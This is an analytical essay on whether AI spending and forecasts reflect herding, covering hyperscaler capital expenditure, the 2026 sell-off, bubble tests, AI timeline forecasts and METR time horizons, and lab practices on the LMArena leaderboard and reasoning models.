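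Andy Jassy of Amazon talks more about AI itself. In October 2026 he called it "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and told investors, "We can fund this plan." *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the call, reports that he also said Amazon had to invest to keep its lead in cloud computing. But he expects six to eight leading AI models of similar quality to coexist within two or three years, and most companies to use several of them. That forecast does not fit the view that the first lab to reach some threshold will take everything. Amazon sells computing power to many labs, so it can do well whichever of them wins.

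All of these statements are weak evidence of what executives privately think. The executives were speaking to people whose money or approval they needed, which gave them a reason not to say that fear of rivals drove their decisions.

### DeepSeek and the price of AI

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

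This was the kind of public surprise that should break a fragile information cascade. If hyperscalers were building mainly because other hyperscalers were, some of them should have reconsidered. They announced their plans for 2025 within days of the shock, or just before it, and then spent more than they had planned:

| Company | Plan for 2025, January or February | Actual spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
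| Amazon | about $100 billion | $128 billion |
| Alphabet | about $75 billion | $91 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | $72 billion |

Microsoft came closest to pulling back. Analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported in February 2025 that it had canceled some data center leases, and its capital expenditure fell from $22.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $21.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025, before reaching $34.9 billion in the third.

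Cheaper AI is bad news for chip sellers but not necessarily for companies that buy chips. Meta's shares rose on the day Nvidia's crashed. The effect on demand for computing depends on how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper. If each task needs 90% less computing, total demand halves if people run five times as many tasks and doubles if they run twenty times as many. Executives who expected total demand to grow had no reason to cut spending. Meta still reasons this way. It expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and to spend more on data centers.

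The DeepSeek shock is evidence against a fragile cascade, but it can't show whether companies were spending to compete with each other or because they sincerely believed cheap AI would find more customers.

### The 2026 sell-off

The fall in AI shares in October and November 2026 is a better test, because this time investors worried about the spending itself. The chip companies in the PHLX index lost a quarter of their value over the two months, according to 24/7 Wall St.

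Alphabet's shares fell nearly 13% on October 29, the day after it reported quarterly capital expenditure of $51.4 billion, more than its operations brought in, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). The fall erased more than $500 billion in market value. *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Alphabet had kept its plan for 2026 and that its finance chief expected capital expenditure to "increase significantly" in 2027.

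Amazon reported its results after the market closed that day, so Jassy knew what had just happened to Alphabet. He kept Amazon's 2026 spending figure at $220 billion and said the company would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Its shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading. Meta had raised the bottom of its spending range by $5 billion a week earlier. Of the four companies, only Microsoft lowered its figure, by $5 billion, which it blamed on late deliveries of capacity from outside providers.

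None of the four announced a cut in response to investors. If executives took their beliefs from the stock market, or built what shareholders wanted, at least one should have wavered. This favors the contest explanation, but only somewhat.

The companies had little time to react, because only two months of the year remained and long contracts covered much of the spending. Even a company that followed investors' opinions might therefore have kept its plan. If such a company had a 60% chance of keeping its plan, and a company in a contest had a 90% chance, then someone who had considered the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of a contest from 50% to 60%.

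Executives may also have stayed optimistic after investors lost confidence, because they see their own order books before anyone else does and cloud sales were growing fast. Continued spending is therefore good evidence that executives don't just follow share prices, but not that they doubt AI and spend out of fear.

Investors did not clearly reject the spending. Alphabet's advertising business had also disappointed them, and the portfolio manager David Wagner thought the company's cloud division had done its job and "the problem is everything else." Amazon had missed sales expectations and given a cautious holiday forecast. Meta's shares rose by as much as 7% even though its free cash flow turned negative and it raised the low end of its spending plan. When the wider market fell in early November, Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and returns, and also about whether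 the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

The companies gave their October guidance before the November falls, so their 2027 budgets will be a much better test of how they react. Fitzgerald expects the four to spend about $1 trillion that year. They could also slow down without announcing it. To reach even the bottom of their guidance for 2026, Alphabet has to spend $63 billion in the fourth quarter, 23% more than in the third, and Meta has to spend $49 billion, 41% more. A shortfall could mean that executives got nervous, or equally that more deliveries arrived late.

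Lenders and shareholders may eventually decide whether the spending continues. In the simple contest model, firms keep spending until the prize looks smaller or they can't raise the money. Alphabet raised its new $84.8 billion before the sell-off. A company that needs to sell shares after a 13% fall has to give up a larger stake to raise the same amount, and an AI lab without a profitable search engine has fewer alternatives to selling shares.

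### Testing for a bubble

Economists have several ways to test for a bubble directly, without relying on a later fall in prices.

Before the autumn sell-off, BIS calculated the long-term earnings growth that would justify the share prices of the 30 largest American companies, and compared it with each company's past earnings growth. For the largest companies, the growth implied by the price was well above recent historical benchmarks. It often exceeded even the rapid growth that some technology firms have achieved over their fairly short histories. BIS regards the prices as a source of vulnerability rather than proof of a bubble.

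The same method gives a less demanding result for Alphabet after its fall. Excluding the loss on its stakes, Alphabet earned $2.67 a share in the third quarter, or $10.68 at an annual rate. Its shares fell from about $325 before the results, or 30 times earnings, to about $283, or 26 times. If investors want a return of 9% a year, dividends are negligible, and the shares trade at an ordinary 18 times earnings in ten years, then earnings had to grow by 14.9% a year to justify the old price and by 13.3% to justify the new one. Neither rate is absurd for a company whose revenue has just grown by 25%. A drop of 1.6 percentage points in expected annual growth is enough to lower the share price by 13%, so a fall of that size need not reflect much change in anyone's view of AI.

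Such results depend heavily on the return investors require. If investors accept 7% a year, earnings need to grow by only 11.2% to justify the lower price. The results also assume that reported earnings are reliable, but spending reduces those earnings only after a delay. Alphabet spreads the cost of a server over about six years. If it spreads the cost of buildings over twenty, a year of capital expenditure at the third-quarter rate will add around $26 billion to its annual costs, about 16% of its current operating income.

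Another kind of test looks only at how prices move. The economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed the best-known version, which fits an equation such as

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = a + b·yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where y is the price of a share relative to its dividends or earnings, and e is random noise. In normal times b is zero or negative, so a high ratio tends to stay where it is or come down. If b is positive, the ratio climbs faster the higher it gets. With a = −0.6 and b = 0.03 in monthly data, a share at 20 times earnings stays there on average. One at 30 rises by 0.3 a month, and one at 40 by 0.6. A bubble that bursts would be hard to detect in a single long stretch of data, so the test fits the equation to many overlapping periods and looks for the strongest sign of a positive b. In American data going back to 1871, it picked out the months before the 1929 crash and the dot-com boom.

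A positive result for AI shares would show that their prices had been accelerating relative to earnings, but not why. Investors could produce the same pattern without making a mistake if they learned in quick succession that a technology worked better than expected. The test can also miss a bubble in which earnings are inflated too. For example, if circular deals double a company's profits and its share price also doubles, its price-to-earnings ratio stays the same.

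The study of American industries by Greenwood, Shleifer and You is a rougher guide. AI companies have recently been issuing new stock, which was one of the study's warning signs. Chip shares fell by a quarter over October and November, but that is well short of the study's 40% threshold for a crash.

### Why lenders seem less excited than shareholders

Shareholders value AI companies as if they will earn exceptionally high profits, but private lenders charge them about the same interest rates as other companies. *Financing the AI boom* found that AI firms paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate on private credit loans, while other firms paid 6.1. The difference remained insignificant after adjusting for features of the loans and the borrowers. The paper concludes that either lenders underestimate the risk of AI investments or shareholders overestimate the profits.

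A third possibility is that both are right. For example, an AI company and an ordinary company might each owe $60 million, with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of ending up worth only $30 million. If they succeed, the AI company will be worth $500 million and the ordinary one $100 million. Lenders to either company would get back $57 million on average, so they should charge both the same interest. The AI company's shares would be worth $396 million and the ordinary company's $36 million, because only shareholders benefit from the larger success.

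The lenders and shareholders are also mostly judging different companies. The study's loans averaged $169 million and went to businesses that a database classed as AI, big data or cloud technology. The high share prices belong mostly to very large companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet, so lenders could be right about a small data company even if shareholders are wrong about Nvidia.

Changes over time may be more informative than the gap itself. BIS found that by June 2026 the cost of insuring against default had begun to rise for some AI firms, while share prices still reflected the possibility of large gains. Lenders have less reason than shareholders to be overly optimistic and more reason to notice when a borrower takes on too much debt. If lenders keep charging more, smaller AI companies will be affected long before the hyperscalers.

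### The case for the spending

People who think the spending is justified can point to growing demand from customers. AWS's sales grew by 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in nearly five years, and Google's cloud sales more than doubled. AWS's operating profit rose to $17.8 billion in the quarter from $11.4 billion a year earlier, and Google's cloud margin widened to 36%. The telecom companies that laid cable in the late 1990s for traffic that didn't exist had no comparable growth or profits.

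Computing power is also scarce. Amazon's Andy Jassy said in October that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as fast. Alphabet has been renting extra capacity even though this lowers its margins, which suggests it has little of its own to spare.

AWS's operating profit grew by $6.4 billion a quarter, or about $26 billion a year, which allows a rough estimate of the return on Amazon's capital expenditure. Amazon spent $116 billion in the year before that growth and $211 billion during it. If the first year's spending produced all of the extra profit, the return is 22%. If it took both years' spending, the return is 8%. The difference matters because shareholders would barely be satisfied with 8%, whereas 22% would justify a great deal of building. The return is probably between the two, since some of the newer data centers are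 already in use and others are unfinished. It may be higher, because the calculation includes all of Amazon's spending on warehouses and robots but only AWS's profit.

Strong sales could also explain why the hyperscalers' plans move together, without any of them copying another. The hyperscalers serve many of the same customers, so they all find out at about the same time when those customers want more computing power.

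Sales figures don't show how much of the demand would remain if investors lost confidence. Some of the scarce chips go to banks and retailers that pay out of their profits, but others go to labs that pay partly with money from investors, including the hyperscalers themselves. The shortage also may not last until 2029, when everybody's new data centers will be running. Jassy expects AWS to reach $1 trillion in annual sales within five to ten years. Getting there in ten years requires growth of about 18% a year, a rate AWS has managed before, while getting there in five requires 40%.

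## Forecasts of AI progress and how they turned out

Spending shows only indirectly what a company expects from AI. Dated forecasts are easier to judge, because anyone can compare them with one another and, later, with what happened. Since 2020, several kinds of forecasters have come to expect advanced AI much sooner, as these median or central dates from Sarma and colleagues show:

| Source | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
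|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Survey of AI researchers | Full automation of labor | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus | AGI, by a fairly easy definition | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Models based on computing power | Human-level or transformative AI | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (in 2025) |

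Some lab leaders already expected powerful AI soon, and their forecasts have changed less. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he predicted AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a survey in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI does arrive, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date among superforecasters, who have unusually good records on short-term questions, was 2047.

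These groups' forecasts have moved in the same direction but remain far apart. Amodei and the median expert differ by more than 20 years, a larger gap than would be likely if the groups were mostly copying one another. Definitions explain part of the gap, since small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers' dates for AI outperforming people at every task and for AI fully automating labor were 69 years apart, even though the two milestones sound almost the same.

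Experts' and superforecasters' views on AI show some signs of converging. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in the summer of 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. Superforecasters may have deferred to the experts, or both groups may have reacted to the same new models. In an earlier tournament, however, superforecasters and experts debated the risks of AI for months and still disagreed substantially at the end, which suggests that they don't readily adopt each other's views.

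Habit could also make forecasts agree. Sarma and colleagues cite research, based on limited data, which found that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The researchers surveyed in 2023 placed it 24 years away, and so did the median expert in 2026. If these forecasts came from habit, the two groups could agree without copying each other or having good evidence.

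### One chart behind many forecasts

Many forecasters rely on the same measurements from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times people on a set of software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. On METR's chart of horizons by release date, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

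Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, call this trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. *METR Time Horizons* cites the trend's recent speed as a sign that AGI may be about three years away. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict future results on the same test.

A simple formula shows how such dates depend on the chart. If the current horizon is h, AI needs to reach H, and horizons double every d months, the wait is

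d × log₂(H/h)

In April 2026, the longest horizon at a stricter 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought that AI would need a horizon of three years, or about 6,000 working hours, before a lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI coding. At his old doubling time of 5.5 months, reaching that horizon would take 66 months. He then cut the doubling time to 4 months, largely because of METR's data, which reduces the total to 48 months. He also cut the required horizon to one year because a new model had impressed him, which removes another 6 months. His published dates are earlier, partly because his group's model includes AI speeding up AI research.

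Any error in the chart can therefore become an error in many forecasts at once. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of four months, that moves a forecast by only about five months. Errors in the doubling time would affect forecasts more. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although METR hasn't published the data needed to check whether it used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

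The time-horizon scale, which measures tasks by how long they take people, may be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Earlier progress may have looked faster partly because models were moving through this easier range.

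The chart has also become less precise as fewer tasks remain that are hard for models. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that the abilities used in AI research are getting harder to measure.

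Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks forecasters who rely on METR's time-horizon chart share a large upward error. He compared the chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the horizons he inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 40-fold error would shift forecasts by about 21 months, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. His data leave out Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. Real work also differs from METR's tasks, which raises the separate question of whether benchmark scores measure useful ability.

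### When one estimate moves a whole group

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has tried to rely less on the chart. In their August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged the chart's "huge weaknesses" and added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

Three months later, METR's work changed the group's forecast again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and their four co-authors all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a lab's human researchers would probably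 arrive in 2027. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of the six, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters were therefore like the firms in the cascade model, which see one another's decisions but not the research behind them. They had good reason to trust an evaluator with unusual access, and they explained exactly what had changed their minds. But their six forecasts relied mostly on METR's estimate, so they add little independent evidence that AI will arrive soon.

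The group has also moved its forecasts to later dates, which suggests that its members were not just copying others' optimism. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, then made it earlier again in response to evidence from 2026.

### Forecasts and budgets that support each other

Investors can mistake a lab's forecast and its budget for two independent signs that AI will arrive soon. Sarma and colleagues treat technology companies' spending as an implicit forecast, which they consider more credible than talk because the companies stand to lose money. By their account, the best-funded project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over a decade, less than 1% of what the largest technology companies now spend each year.

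The boldest forecasts often come from the companies that spend the most, because a company that expects AGI soon will both say so and build for it. Suppose an investor puts the chance of AGI within five years at 20%, and thinks a lab is twice as likely to predict it if it is coming as if it isn't. The prediction should raise her estimate to 33%. If she then treats the lab's data center as separate evidence of the same strength, her estimate rises to 50%. But if the data center follows entirely from the prediction, it adds no new evidence, and her estimate should stay at 33%.

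The spending adds some information because it shows that the lab probably believes what it says. But fear of falling behind is one reason to discount the spending as evidence, and Sarma and colleagues add that the largest companies may have few other attractive ways to invest so much money.

Their review is not entirely consistent about which evidence is independent. It argues that spending is not independent confirmation, yet rates capital investment as a highly robust signal on a scale meant to reflect consistency and independence. It also calls surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models independent approaches, but warns that forecasters and labs share social networks and incentives that can produce correlated errors. Forecasts have shifted toward earlier dates, but that shift deserves less weight than several independent confirmations would.

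### Most capability forecasts were too low

So far, the clearest shared error among outside forecasters has been underestimating AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted scores on three AI benchmarks and the date of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

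The same people were too optimistic about clean energy, so general caution about technology doesn't explain these errors. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The four AI failures are not independent, because two concerned mathematics and all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models.

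Later forecasts also often underestimated the pace of progress. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to solve 33% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest METR time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

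People who follow AI closely also underestimated its progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take people 24 hours. A new model reached about 12 hours in February, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. By March she had raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She had also predicted a best score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November (Epoch AI newsletter, November 11, 2026). The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the extra 5 points amount to about four months of progress.

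Scores also rose quickly on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many fields. The best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The use of tools may account for some of the rise.

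Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis. This is consistent with a 60% forecast, but the timing would have surprised most of the panel, since 60% spread evenly over fifteen years is only 4 percentage points a year.

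Murphy and colleagues found that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of what lab leaders were predicting. Because the panel has repeatedly forecast too little progress, its disagreement with the labs is weak evidence that the labs expect too much. The labs' boldest predictions remain unsettled. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that powerful AI systems would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, and that period has not ended.

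### Predictions of fast progress that failed

Enthusiasts have overestimated AI too. A survey for 2025 attracted 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
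| RE-Bench | AI research engineering (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

This unusually optimistic group was about right overall, though it was too optimistic about one benchmark and too pessimistic about two. It gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to "high," which OpenAI did. That mistake matters for safety because people who think a danger is distant have less reason to prepare for it.

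*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measurable predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its forecasters also overestimated progress on the coding and research benchmarks in the 2025 survey, even though three of them finished in the top 41 of more than 400 participants. Those benchmarks matter most to the scenario because it depends on AI taking over AI research.

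Some of these misses were short delays. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen good arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. AI did not reach it by then, but appeared to pass eight hours about six months later.

Driverless cars have taken much longer than forecast. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's robotaxi service began carrying passengers in June 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in the passenger seat of each. A driverless car has to handle rare situations safely, so strong average performance is not enough. AI agents that do important work unsupervised may face the same problem, and forecasts based on benchmarks can easily miss it.

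### Revenue and productivity

The survey's median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by December 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, about 4.8 times as much as a year earlier. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that the growth rates many of them used would have led to at most $19.2 billion even with the right one.

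Investors could still be far too optimistic about profits, even though revenue beat that forecast. The four largest hyperscalers spent $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, more than thirteen times the three labs' annualized revenue.

People have sometimes overestimated how much AI improves their productivity. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomized trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked with and without AI tools from early 2025. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Later tools are much better, and METR's November 2026 estimate implies that AI is now speeding up research at Anthropic considerably. The trial is still a reason to be cautious about staff surveys at AI companies, including one in which Anthropic's employees reported that AI had doubled their coding speed.

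AI also remains weaker at work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its employees found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who correctly predicted every coding score could still overestimate how much AI would help a company choose its next research project.

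### Storm's case that scaling must fail

The economist Servaas Storm made one of the most sweeping predictions that AI would disappoint. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, argued that building ever larger systems must fail and that the investment bubble would burst. He gave four reasons:

1. More than $5 trillion of planned data center investment by 2030 won't pay off, because revenue will be too low and the cost of running AI will rise faster than sales.
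2. Companies will have to borrow enormous sums to buy chips that may be obsolete within two or three years.
3. Shortages of workers, equipment and grid connections will stretch construction of a large data center from about two years to perhaps seven or more.
4. Language models already show diminishing returns from scaling and will remain untrustworthy, because they match patterns without a proper model of the world.

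Storm's technical argument has held up worst. In the year after he wrote, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster than its earlier trend, and AI helped settle a famous mathematical problem. Labs had improved their training methods as well as building larger systems, so these results don't prove that scale alone will lead to AGI. But they are hard to reconcile with his claim that more computing power had largely stopped helping. His claims about reliability are better supported, since models still do poorly on some tasks that require judgment.

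Storm's prediction about construction has been partly right, since equipment is scarce and some capacity has arrived late. But the hyperscalers are still spending far more than in 2025, and nothing so far suggests that typical construction times are approaching seven years.

Storm's financial arguments have held up better. Companies have turned to bonds, private loans and new shares, as he expected. Growing cloud profits count against his claim that the spending can't pay off, but they go to the companies that rent out computing power and are weak evidence of whether the labs will be profitable. Nobody can yet know the return on investments planned through 2030, and the chips bought in 2025 have not reached the age at which he expected them to become obsolete.

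Many investors already shared some of Storm's doubts. He cites a November 2025 Bank of America survey in which more than half of fund managers said AI shares were in a bubble. On balance, they also thought companies were investing too much. Many of them probably owned AI shares anyway, to keep up with the index.

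## Benchmarks and copied research directions

Labs use benchmarks to decide what to build and to advertise their models. When one lab publishes a high score on a public test, its rivals see what is possible and train their next models with the same test in mind. Investors who can't judge a model themselves can compare scores, and journalists can report which lab is in first place. A score means little without others to compare it to, so each lab benefits from reporting results on the tests its rivals use.

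Public benchmarks should in principle make herding less likely, because they let everyone see some of the evidence behind a rival's decisions. But if a benchmark is flawed, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake.

In 2024 and early 2025, the most influential ranking of chatbots was Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. If model A scores a and model B scores b, the chance that a visitor prefers A is

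1/(1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A 20-point lead means that people prefer the leader about 53% of the time, and a lead that small can be enough for first place.

### Publishing the best of 27 versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. In the first three months of 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

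This practice raises published scores even when all the versions are equally good. The margins of error on the scores that Singh and colleagues obtained were about 20 points either way, so the luck of the votes gives a score a standard deviation of about 10 points. A lab that tests n identical versions and publishes the highest score will, on average, overstate its model's quality by this much:

| Versions tested | 1 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 54 |
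|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points above the true score | 0 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 23 |

In practice the versions differ in quality, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a better model. If true quality varies as much as luck does, the top scorer of 27 versions will score about 28 points above the average version, and about half of that lead will reflect better quality.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice on the live site under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. By my arithmetic, a gap that large between identical models should occur a little under a quarter of the time, so the result isn't surprising, but it shows that some differences in rank mean little. They also ran a simulation, but their paper reports its results inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another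 gives about 50 from twenty.

Labs can also train models to do well on the leaderboard. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's comparisons. To test the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different amounts of it. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other kinds of tasks.

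Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a lab with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena replied that any developer was welcome to submit more models for testing.

Selective publication can't explain years of rising scores. Testing 54 versions instead of 27 adds only about 3 points, as the table shows, so a lab gets most of the benefit once. Selective publication has a more serious effect on the order of the leading labs. Google took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI on November 20, and Google again on November 21. Singh and colleagues think Google could hardly have done this without testing several versions at once. If labs are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly tied, as some of the racing models predict, then a ranking in which chance decides the leader could add to the pressure on all of them.

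### The Llama 4 dispute

The best-known dispute about the leaderboard began in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. In the launch announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta reported a score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the version Meta let people download was different and lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

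LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters (Willison, 2025). The ordinary version scored below several older models on the site, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AINews).

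heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labeled the model as experimental and that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. Meta said it routinely tried many variants. Whatever Meta's intentions, anyone who took the score of 1,417 as a measure of the downloadable model overestimated that model.

LMArena issued its statement within three days of the launch. People could catch the discrepancy quickly because Meta had published the ordinary model. If a lab keeps its best model private and announces only a score, outsiders can't make the same check.

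### How reasoning models spread

Labs copy one another's methods as well as their choice of tests. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Labs train these models largely by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones. Most of OpenAI's main rivals had a reasoning model within six months:

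| Developer | First reasoning model | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 28, 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 98 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | January 20, 2025 | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 165 |
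| Mistral | Magistral | June 10, 2025 | 271 |

The followers had much better evidence than firms in a cascade do, even though these dates look like herding. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a difficult high school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Rivals could check the improvement themselves by paying to use o1-preview. On METR's measure of task length, the best models went from tasks that take a person about 4 minutes in 2023 to about 40 minutes with o1, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*.

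Some followers had also done part of the work already. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview appeared, DeepSeek described the training algorithm it later used for R1. Google researchers published a study in August 2024 on improving answers by letting models compute for longer. The first followers could hardly have released their own models in ten or eleven weeks if they had started from nothing.

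Researchers went wrong more often when they could see OpenAI's result but not its method. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, and many outsiders guessed that it searched through branching trees of possible steps. DeepSeek tried this and could not make it work well at scale. Simply rewarding correct final answers worked much better, raising one of its models from 15.6% to 71% on the same mathematics exam. DeepSeek explained this in its paper on the full R1 model, so later labs knew the method as well as the result.

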